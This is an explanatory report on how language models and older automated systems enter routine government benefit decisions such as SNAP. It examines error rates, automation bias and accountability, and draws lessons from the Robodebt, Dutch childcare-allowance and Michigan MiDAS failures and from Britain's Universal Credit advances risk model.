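# Oversight of language models in routine government decisions

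## How a routine government decision is made, and where language models now enter

In an administrative decision, a public body applies rules to a person or an organisation, for example by granting a benefit, refusing asylum or awarding a contract. American agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Officials have used computers for this work for decades. They now also use language models, AI systems that produce text from text, to summarise files, look up rules and draft letters.

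Three groups of staff are involved. Caseworkers handle individual cases, either deciding claims for the state or advising claimants for a charity. Analysts write the reports and briefings that ministers and senior officials work from. Procurement staff write tenders, score bids and award contracts for the goods and services the state buys, including the AI tools their colleagues use. A caseworker's mistake usually affects one household, but a mistake in an analyst's report can shape a policy for everyone, and a badly chosen tool affects every case it is used on.

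### One food-benefit application

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. About 36 million people receive it, Blake reports in Newsweek's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises the programme, and the states take and decide applications.

An application starts with a form, which the household files online or at a local welfare office. Agencies have used software at this intake stage for some time. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to the states, describes how Kentucky scans documents into its case system by character recognition and how Georgia's automated phone agents take changes of address in several languages and flag them for a worker. A language model can also answer an applicant's questions in ordinary words, but it can misread a pay stub or give a wrong answer. Small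 errors matter because a household can lose its benefit over a slight mismatch in reported income between two applications, as Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes. A person whom a chatbot wrongly turns away may never apply, which leaves no file in which anyone could find the error. This risk exists even without chatbots. In 2022, most unemployed Americans who did not claim unemployment insurance believed that they were ineligible, according to Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation as Due Process*.

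Fact-finding comes next. Federal rules require an interview with every SNAP applicant, and the caseworker must check documents on residence and income. USDA says the law requires state civil servants to conduct the interview, but a model may still help prepare questions. Colorado tested such a tool for unemployment claims, in which a worker and a former employer often give different accounts. One model suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. A second model drafts the questions, and a caseworker edits them. If the tool misses a topic and the caseworker does not notice, the fact that would have settled the claim may never enter the file. Asking too many questions also burdens the claimant.

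The caseworker then has to make sense of the file: the form, the payslips, the interview notes and perhaps earlier decisions. A model can condense all this to a page, as it already does for British asylum caseworkers. If the summary contains an invented fact, the caseworker can catch it by checking the file. A relevant fact left out of the summary is harder to catch because nothing on the page prompts the caseworker to look for it. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) raises the same worry about policy work, where a chatbot's selection of material shapes what an official goes on to think about.

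Help seems most welcome when officials have to look up rules. Colorado's code on labour and employment is nearly 400,000 words long, and one employee of California's unemployment agency still called himself "the new guy" after seventeen years. A model can find a passage in seconds, but it can also state a rule that does not exist in the same confident tone. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) attributes this error to a lack of testing on the actual task. Advisers who help claimants face the same risk. Community justice workers, most of them volunteers who help people get benefits, piloted an AI assistant in Alaska and are now extending it to Arizona and Texas, according to LawNext's *Frontline Justice and Josef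 Partner on Multi-State Rollout of AI* (2026).

Only state civil servants may make the final decision on SNAP eligibility. A software tool can flag a discrepancy or recommend a result, but a person must act before its output takes effect, an arrangement called "human in the loop". The caseworker may still accept a flag on a correct case, or assume a faulty case is correct because the tool did not flag it.

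After the decision, officials write out the reasons and send the household a notice. Language models can draft both fluently, put them into plain language and translate them. The danger is that the reasons read well but don't match the caseworker's actual grounds. Rystrøm and colleagues stress that a model's explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the basis of its own output. It is even less certain to reflect the caseworker's reasoning. The notice must also meet formal requirements, including specific wording and a deadline. If a redraft drops a compulsory sentence, the state's action is faulty even if the denial was right.

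Some finished cases then go through an internal check. Each state reviews a monthly sample of households that receive SNAP and of households that it has refused, suspended or cut off, and USDA reviews part of that sample again. This is called a quality sample, or a dip sample in British departments. Michigan has added a check before payment. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) covers testimony in which an official told state senators that a language-model tool can read every case, while staff could manually review only a relatively small number. The tool also raises false alarms, and staff may look less closely at the files it doesn't flag. If the checker's tool runs on the same model as the caseworker's, both may miss the same fact.

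A household that disagrees with the decision can ask for a hearing. Either side can use a model to prepare, though this adds another chance of misstating the file. Whoever hears the case needs a decision record, meaning stored material that lets a reviewer reconstruct what was known, what the model supplied and why the official decided as they did. Without it, nobody at the hearing can tell whether a mistake was the caseworker's or the model's. States that want to use AI in SNAP must tell USDA how they will audit the technology's individual actions to support an appeal.

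### Four kinds of system

In these offices, "AI" refers to very different kinds of systems. Rystrøm and colleagues divide public-sector systems into five classes. Two of these classes cover single-purpose learned models and differ in whether experts can inspect the logic. Merging those two leaves four kinds, which are enough for routine decisions.

Systems that apply fixed rules in code, such as the eligibility platforms of Texas and California, do what programmers wrote. Failures in those two platforms have typically come from wrongly coded rules. Such an error repeats in every similar case, and an auditor can trace it to a line of code. Rules that are easy to read can still do harm; for instance, a rule that refuses anyone out of work for more than six months may refuse women on maternity leave.

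A risk score is a number, computed from past cases, that ranks people or claims by their chance of an outcome such as fraud or error. Nevada's SNAP software produces one for potential payment errors. Risk scores reproduce patterns in past practice, including its inequalities, but an agency can compare them with what turned out to be true and count the false alarms.

Language-model assistants produce text for an official, who then acts. An outside company has usually trained the model for general purposes, so the agency controls neither the training data nor the design. The model's errors also depend on how a request is worded. In small tests with prompts like those officials might write, Marsh found that changing the intended audience could reverse the model's assessment of the same evidence, even when the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer.

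Finally, agents complete whole cases. They gather documents, query databases, apply rules and produce a result without an official acting at each step. Rystrøm and colleagues consider the use of agents in government to be in its infancy, but some agencies are moving toward it. Ho and colleagues cite a state agency that says its system taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month. An agent has no single output to check, so supervision has to happen while it runs.

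A state need only notify USDA of listed uses of bots that follow fixed rules, but it needs the department's prior approval to use AI.

The longest record of harm in this field comes from fixed rules and risk scores, and part of it applies directly to language models. Newer software does not remove organisational problems such as pressure to save staff time, officials who trust a screen, and managers who cannot explain what they bought. But the errors themselves differ. A coding mistake affects thousands of people in the same way, which helps lawyers and auditors spot it, while a language model may get one file wrong and a nearly identical file right. A risk score is also separate from the file, so a researcher can see whether the official followed it. A language model's summary contains no recommendation to reject, and it changes what the official knows before they begin to judge the case.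 Scholars often overlook such differences. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of 91 widely cited papers on AI in government drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support.

### Error, deference and the accountability gap

An error is a departure from what the law and the true facts of a case require. The error can be in the result, such as when an eligible family gets nothing, or in the procedure, such as when a correct refusal arrives late and without an explanation.

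Deference means that officials adopt a machine's output without making their own judgment. This saves time, and it is harmless when the output is right. Automation bias is the harmful form, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to commission errors, in which officials act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Officials may also show selective adherence, which means following machine advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, also harms claimants.

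Agencies often cite the override rate, the share of cases in which the official departs from the machine's output. The rate alone is not very informative, because it can be low either when the tool is excellent or when officials are inattentive. Lawyers therefore ask for meaningful human involvement, which requires that the official have the authority, information and time to reach a different result.

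An accountability gap opens when a decision harms someone and nobody responsible for it can explain and correct it. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked. Michigan holds its eligibility specialists responsible for every SNAP decision, but officials have not disclosed how often the new case reader flags a case wrongly. A specialist without that figure has to guess how far to trust a flag. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil-liberties group, has requested the records and wants to know what evidence the state has that the tool works.

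### How well officials do without the machine

A machine's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often unaided officials fail at the same task, and they fail often. Ho and colleagues report that American states made about 90% of first unemployment payments within three weeks before the pandemic, but that this share fell to nearly 50% during it and did not pass 80% again until 2023. Federal auditors ask that 75% of a state's sampled determinations pass a review of their fact-finding, use of the law and written reasoning, but states met that standard only 52% of the time from 2010 to 2019. Magesh and colleagues also describe "benefits roulette", in which the assigned adjudicator may affect the result more than the facts do.

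For SNAP, one figure comes up again and again: 44% of denials are wrong. Magesh and colleagues give it in that form. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, treats the same statistic as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly turned away or cut off. Both readings are too strong. The number is the case and procedural error rate, and USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* sets out what goes into it. Reviewers take cases in which a state denied, terminated or suspended benefits, whether or not the household was eligible, and count any fault in the decision, the notice, the procedure or the timing. The breakdown for fiscal year 2023 looks like this:

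| Fault | Share of denials, terminations and suspensions |
|---|---|
| Decision itself inaccurate | 17% |
| Notice inaccurate | 18% |
| Notice not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| Notice not sent | 7% |
| Action late | 13% |
| At least one fault of any kind | 44.5% |

One case can have several faults, so the rows overlap. The closest figure to a rate of wrong denials is therefore about one in six. The overall rate barely changed the following year, at 43.81%, but USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) shows that state rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

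The lower figure also leaves out some failures. FRAC notes that when an applicant cannot get through to a caseworker for the interview, the state records a proper denial. The omission may be large, since CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants is denied for failing to get through the process. Anyone comparing a machine with the human baseline should therefore first decide which failures to count. Comparing a model's wrong recommendations with the 44% would make the model look better than it is.

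USDA measures payment errors separately, counting benefits that were too high or too low. The payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). Only this rate will cost states money. From 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or above will have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs. FRAC points out that a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero. A tool bought to lower the rate could therefore succeed while more eligible households go without food aid.

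### Deployment in late 2026

That financial pressure explains much of what states are now buying. Michigan's case reader, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, made 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars per review, by Blake's figures. Nevada has spent about $1 million on its risk-scoring software, West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice has arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT Enterprise, Marsh reports, while the Swiss federal government's GovGPT runs on an open model from Meta. Many of these tools are much less capable than frontier models, the most capable available at the time. Colorado's question-drafting tool used a small Meta model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, because claimants' data could not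 leave the agency's secure environment. The most capable commercial models run on their makers' servers. Results from such a tool may understate what a stronger model would do, and test scores for the newest models may not apply to the models caseworkers use.

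## Public inquiries into automated benefit systems that failed

The American states now buying case readers and risk scores hope to cut payment errors without hiring more staff. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan had similar hopes in the 2010s, when they automated checks on people receiving benefits. All three demanded money from tens of thousands of people who did not owe it, or who owed far less. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on a single calculation. The Dutch tax office combined a risk score with a harsh repayment rule, and Michigan let software called MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. None of these systems used a language model, but investigators and courts have worked out in unusual detail how each one went wrong and why it took years to stop.

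Australia has the fullest record. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to the announcement in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

### How Robodebt created debts

In Australia, the amount of an unemployment or student benefit depends on what the recipient earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency run by the Department of Human Services. From 2015 the department compared those reports with the income that employers had declared to the tax office. The tax figures covered longer periods, often a full year. When the two did not match, the department wrote to ask the recipient why. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the gap or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided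 that total evenly across the fortnights in the period.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefit for the other 13. The employer declares A$13,000 for the year, and averaging spreads it over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight. The recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar earned.

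| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$350 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$200 |

The system would calculate a debt of 13 times A$200, or A$2,600. The 10% penalty that the department usually added would bring the bill to A$2,860. The true debt is zero, because the person earned nothing while on benefit.

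In this example, the employer declared the right total and the recipient reported the right income. The error comes entirely from averaging that income over the wrong period. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have averaged the income over those 13 fortnights and found A$1,000 in each and no debt. But employers only had to give the tax year. Some recipients confirmed the annual total because it was accurate, and nobody had warned them that the system would average it. Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case, had worked full time for half a tax year and then claimed a student benefit, which is almost exactly the pattern in the table.

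Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the Royal Commission, analysed government data on recipients who had earnings and published the results on Austaxpolicy. Fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income across the tax year. The department could have known before it started that averaging was often inaccurate. In 2014 its own analysis had compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. In some cases averaging produced a result more favourable to the recipient.

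### What the department stopped doing

Centrelink already compared tax records with benefit records before it automated the process. The older process found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated roughly 20,000 of the most suspicious. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply pay details. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, his report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017) compared this workload with the new plan, which called for about 783,000 reviews in a single year.

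The department could reach that number only by giving the work to recipients. It stopped using its powers to get information from employers, so recipients had to find the proof themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. Centrelink's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. The department also left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to reach them. Officials went ahead anyway, and by late January 2017 they had averaged the earnings of 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

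Glenn gives the example of a complaint from "Ms C", who had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. The system gave her a debt of A$4,386. One employer had closed and another had archived its records. She asked for a reassessment, but a debt collector demanded the full sum while she was waiting. A manual recalculation in January 2017 cut the debt to A$508. By then she had emailed the minister to say that the stress had caused her to lose a job and have suicidal thoughts.

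### Who warned the government, and why it carried on

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful because the law required officials to assess income using actual fortnightly earnings. In early 2015 the department told Human Services that the plan would need legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks later still depended on averaging but did not use the word, and it included an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the Social Services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why legislation was no longer considered necessary. Morrison has rejected that finding.

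Staff saw the problem in individual files. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor that the new process could not collect the information an officer needs to investigate a discrepancy properly. She then raised her concerns with her directors and, in January 2017, emailed the head of the department. The Commission found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns. Welfare groups had written to ministers about the false debts a month before that email, and newspapers were reporting them widely. Ministers responded by defending the scheme in the media and by using information about recipients who had complained.

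Some recipients appealed, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled their debts on the ground that an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a fortnight. The department did not appeal a March 2017 decision that stated this clearly. Officials followed the tribunal's directions in each case, collecting other evidence where they had to, but continued to average other recipients' income. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find out that the argument had already succeeded.

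The Ombudsman's investigation was probably the best opportunity to stop the scheme early. Glenn's office asked about its legality in early 2017. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Commission concluded that they had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the penalty, but found that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. He had checked whether the software followed its business rules, which it largely did, but the rules themselves were unlawful.

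Glenn also found it reassuring that about 20% of reviews ended with no debt, a share similar to that under the manual process. He objected to critics who called this an error rate, and he was right that it did not measure errors. But the other 80% did not show how many debts were accurate, because it included people who had never answered a letter and whose debts came from averaging alone. Ministers and officials cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

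In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had it finalised nor acted on it. Litigation finally ended the practice. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Amato's case followed. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on averaged data alone in November 2019, five years after its own lawyers first raised the problem.

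### What happened afterwards in Australia

Starting in 2020, the government refunded or cancelled the affected debts. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid back A$751 million. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower. Cabinet had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten, the minister for government services, quoted the Commission's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million.

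A first class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of about A$112 million. The Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that named officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026. People who had repaid money on a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them, and anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead. Close relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to a death and they became mentally ill as a result. People get nothing if they answered the first letter with their own income details and the department calculated their debts from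 those.

About 116,000 people have registered. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income*, payments are expected to start at the end of 2026. The court heard that the last individual claims should be paid by July 2028.

Holding individuals responsible has proved harder. The Commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body, the NACC, which published its findings in March 2026. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (NACC, 2026) reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions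 to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Netherlands pays working parents an allowance towards childcare costs. The tax office pays it in advance, parents cover the rest of the bill, and the office settles the account after the year ends. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had to return the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €500 would owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

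From 2013, the tax office used a model trained on earlier cases to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in 2020 and later fined the tax office €2.75 million. Amnesty International found that the staff could see that an application had scored high but not why, so they searched the file without knowing what was supposed to be wrong with it. After the scandal, researchers ran an experiment to test how far Dutch civil servants defer to advice from algorithms.

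Parents got into trouble through investigations of childminding agencies as well as through the model. Special anti-fraud teams stopped the allowance for all the parents on an agency's books, including those against whom they had no evidence. The National Ombudsman criticised one such operation in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote an internal memo concluding that the office had acted wrongly in that case and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. Most of the pressure for an explanation came from a few members of parliament, journalists and a lawyer who represented the parents.

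In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax office. It also blamed parliament for passing a law that left no room for individual circumstances, and administrative judges for failing to protect people from it. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 on the wider fight against benefit fraud and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

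The Dutch state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on further losses, such as a home or a business. Assessing the harm to each parent has taken longer than refunding the false debts in Australia, where officials could identify those debts by how they had been calculated.

### Michigan's MiDAS

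Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a period. If an employer reported pay for a three-month quarter, the software might assign part of that pay to every week, so a person who had lost a job halfway through seemed to have been working while claiming benefits.

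MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking once the benefit ended. Claimants had ten days to answer. If they did not reply, or their answers did not satisfy the software's rules, MiDAS could issue a finding of intentional fraud without any official looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times its value, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a bill of $5,000 before interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

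Michigan later rechecked 22,427 fraud findings that its MiDAS software had made without staff involvement, and 93% of them were wrong. Including cases in which staff had played some part, the state had falsely accused about 40,000 people. Many first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. Those who tried to call had trouble getting through, which the state's Auditor General criticised in 2016. Lawyers for claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year.

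The agency had returned about $21 million by 2017. Compensation for the harm took longer because the state argued that it could not be sued for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in 2024. The sum is small compared with the Australian one, even per person affected.

### What the three failures had in common

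| Cause | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checks removed or weakened | Officials no longer investigated a mismatch before demanding an explanation | Staff reviewed high scores, but anti-fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups | Software issued fraud findings alone |
| No usable reasons | Debt notices did not explain the calculation | Staff saw a score without the grounds for it | Claimants got little explanation of the suspected fraud |
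| Burden of proof on the claimant | Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old or more | Parents had to document their full share of the cost | Silence could count as fraud |
| Appeals did not correct the system | The department fixed single cases and kept the rule | Judges upheld the rule until 2019 | Many claimants missed the deadline without knowing it |

These failures make one another worse. If no official reads the file, an error comes to light only when the claimant objects, and claimants who cannot see how the agency calculated its figure have little basis for objecting. A successful appeal helps nobody else if the agency corrects only that case. Managers see few complaints and conclude that the system works. In February 2017 Human Services told the Ombudsman that complaints amounted to less than 1% of the letters it had sent. Glenn found that when staff reassessed a debt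 after a protest, the department often did not count the protest as a complaint, which is probably one reason the figure was so low.

Putting a person back into the process did not solve the problem by itself. In early 2017, Human Services added a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, which made Robodebt a human-in-the-loop system of a sort. The department still raised unlawful debts for more than two years, and the official at that step could not decide that averaging was wrong. Dutch reviewers did have files to judge, but they did not have the reasons behind the scores, so neither check amounted to meaningful human involvement.

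Pressure to save money and stop fraud preceded the software in both Australia and the Netherlands. Australian ministers had announced a crackdown on welfare cheats, though the Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule. The government had already counted the savings in its budget, so bad pilot results were unwelcome. A draft briefing on the 2015 pilot never reached the head of the department in writing. In the Netherlands, politicians had demanded tougher action after a widely reported fraud by an organised group in 2013.

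The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address these causes. It called for a process to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, publication of those rulings, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts.

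### Was the technology to blame?

Many people who have studied these cases think the software gets too much of the blame. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that the fault lay not with the machine but with people who misjudged what it could do. Good evidence supports this view. From July 2015, before the online system existed, Human Services applied the Robodebt method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and those debts were just as unlawful. Dutch parents would have faced the all-or-nothing rule whether a computer or a clerk had picked their file, and Michigan's fourfold penalty was in state law.

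The policy depended on automation. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, officers would have needed 39 years to do the reviews that Human Services planned to finish in one. The expense of a proper investigation had limited the damage a bad rule could do and ensured that someone looked at the evidence before the state asked for money. Once a demand cost almost nothing to issue, the department had no reason to leave out weak cases. The software also added errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted earnings twice when an employer's name was written in two different ways.

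A later Australian case weakens the claim that good law would have been enough. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* deals with the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the state can suspend or cancel job seekers' benefits. Parliament changed the law on cancellations, but the responsible department did not change its policies, processes or computer system to match, so the software kept applying the old law. The department took a long time to notice, and paused the cancellations in question in September 2024.

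The law and the policy explain why the Australian and Dutch demands were wrong, and automation explains much of their number and speed, at least in Australia. MiDAS is a partial exception, because its main error was the software's own inferences about fraud. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, a law professor who had ruled against averaging as a tribunal member, takes the policy argument further. He thinks that reforms since the Commission protect individual rights better but do little about the structural sources of the risk.

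### What an inquiry can establish

The Royal Commission could compel documents and testimony, so it could prove things that nobody outside the government had been able to prove. Glenn had depended on officials who withheld the key advice, and the lawyers who settled the first class action had not seen many of the relevant documents. The Commission could trace how the word "averaging" disappeared from a draft and who knew about it. This is strong evidence about causes, concealment and responsibility that no audit of the software would have produced. An inquiry's findings are not convictions, however, and the Commission and the NACC examined some of the same events for different purposes and under different legal tests. The NACC found that only two of the six people the Commission had referred to it were corrupt.

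Inquiries are much weaker evidence of how common such failures are. Governments set them up after a scandal, so they leave out systems that work and systems that fail without attracting attention. The Ombudsman's investigation was similarly limited. About 1.57 million people received a Centrelink debt notice in 2016, but only 8% of them got it through the online system that Glenn examined, so his findings do not show how many of the other 92% owed the money. The Dutch and Michigan cases do not give a failure rate either, and adding more scandals would not produce one.

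The findings of these inquiries apply unevenly to language models. An agency can hide legal advice or ignore its tribunals whatever tool it uses, but technical faults would be harder to diagnose in a language model. One formula produced hundreds of thousands of Australian debts, whereas a language model's errors vary from file to file, so investigators would need a record of what it produced in each case. Estimating how often a system goes wrong requires a sample from all the cases it has handled, including those nobody complained about.

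## Audits and field studies of risk scores in welfare offices

An auditor can in principle examine every claim that a risk score has ranked, but few do, because the agency holds the data and its own staff decide which flagged claims were wrong. Government departments, journalists and campaigners have still examined several scores that European welfare offices used on real claimants. In the United States, researchers have studied how child-protection workers use a score to decide which families to investigate.

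### Britain's score for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can request an advance to cover bills until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Government auditors reported 100,000 suspected false claims in the first year and a half of the online service for requesting advances, as Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* In 2021 DWP began using a machine-learning model to score each request before payment. An employee reviews high-scoring requests and decides whether to pay.

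DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, describes unusually good safeguards. Staff who review requests do not see the score or know that the model picked the case. DWP also sends them a random sample of requests as a control group. It compares their decisions on the two groups and estimates that the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection. Because staff do not know which cases the model picked, their trust in the software does not inflate this figure.

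To test for unfairness, DWP calculated two ratios for each group of claimants. The first compares how often the model flagged the group with how often it flagged the largest group. If it flagged 6% of one group and 4% of the largest, the ratio would be 1.5. The second makes the same comparison for how often staff refused the flagged requests. DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it falls outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25. It considers a result good when the two ratios move together, since more flags should then reflect more fraud.

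The model flagged claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and staff refused a larger share of their flagged requests. It also flagged older groups more often, but staff refused a smaller share of their flagged requests. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it.

Nationality is harder to judge. The model flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, but staff refused flagged requests from both at the same rate. DWP counted this as an inconsistency too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model flags 10 of every 100 foreign applicants and 5 of every 100 British ones, and that staff refuse one flagged request in ten from each group. Flags are equally reliable for both groups, and staff find twice as much fraud per head among foreign applicants. But flags delay payments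 to 9 honest people per 100 foreign applicants, compared with 4.5 per 100 British applicants. Whether this is fair depends on how one weighs the reliability of flags against the burden on honest applicants, which DWP's ratios cannot determine.

Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could test. Claimants may answer equality questions when they apply, but fewer than 70% of those the model flagged had given a usable answer, so DWP left out race, sex and disability. In Trendall's article, Amnesty International argues that the department may have built systems nobody can test for discrimination. An internal analysis from February 2024 had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity,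 obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request.

Outsiders have had little access to the model. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. In December 2025 DWP published an official transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but withheld the number of cases the model handles, the model's design and most information about its data, which it thinks could help fraudsters. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, did see classified data. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA closed its inquiry in August 2026 after DWP assured it that nationality is not a risk factor.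 That assurance does not explain the disparity, because a model can flag foreign nationals more often by using other claim details that correlate with nationality.

DWP told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. Trendall reports that the department did not say whether this was more than the model had cost.

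### Why most flagged claims can be correct

DWP says its model is three times better than random selection, but most of the requests it flags could still be legitimate. The proportion that are fraudulent depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all claims that are wrong.

Suppose an office has 10,000 claims, of which 3% are wrong. A model flags 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. The second column shows the same model in an office where 30% of claims are wrong.

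| | 3% of claims wrong | 30% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 180 | 1,800 |
| Correct claims flagged | 970 | 700 |
| All flagged claims | 1,150 | 2,500 |
| Share of flagged claims that are correct | 84% | 28% |

In the first office, 84% of the people the model flags have done nothing wrong. The model wrongly flags only 10% of correct claims, but there are 9,700 of those, so false alarms outnumber the 180 real finds by more than five to one. The model is still useful, because a flagged claim is about five times as likely to be wrong as a random one. It also misses 120 wrong claims among the 8,850 it doesn't flag.

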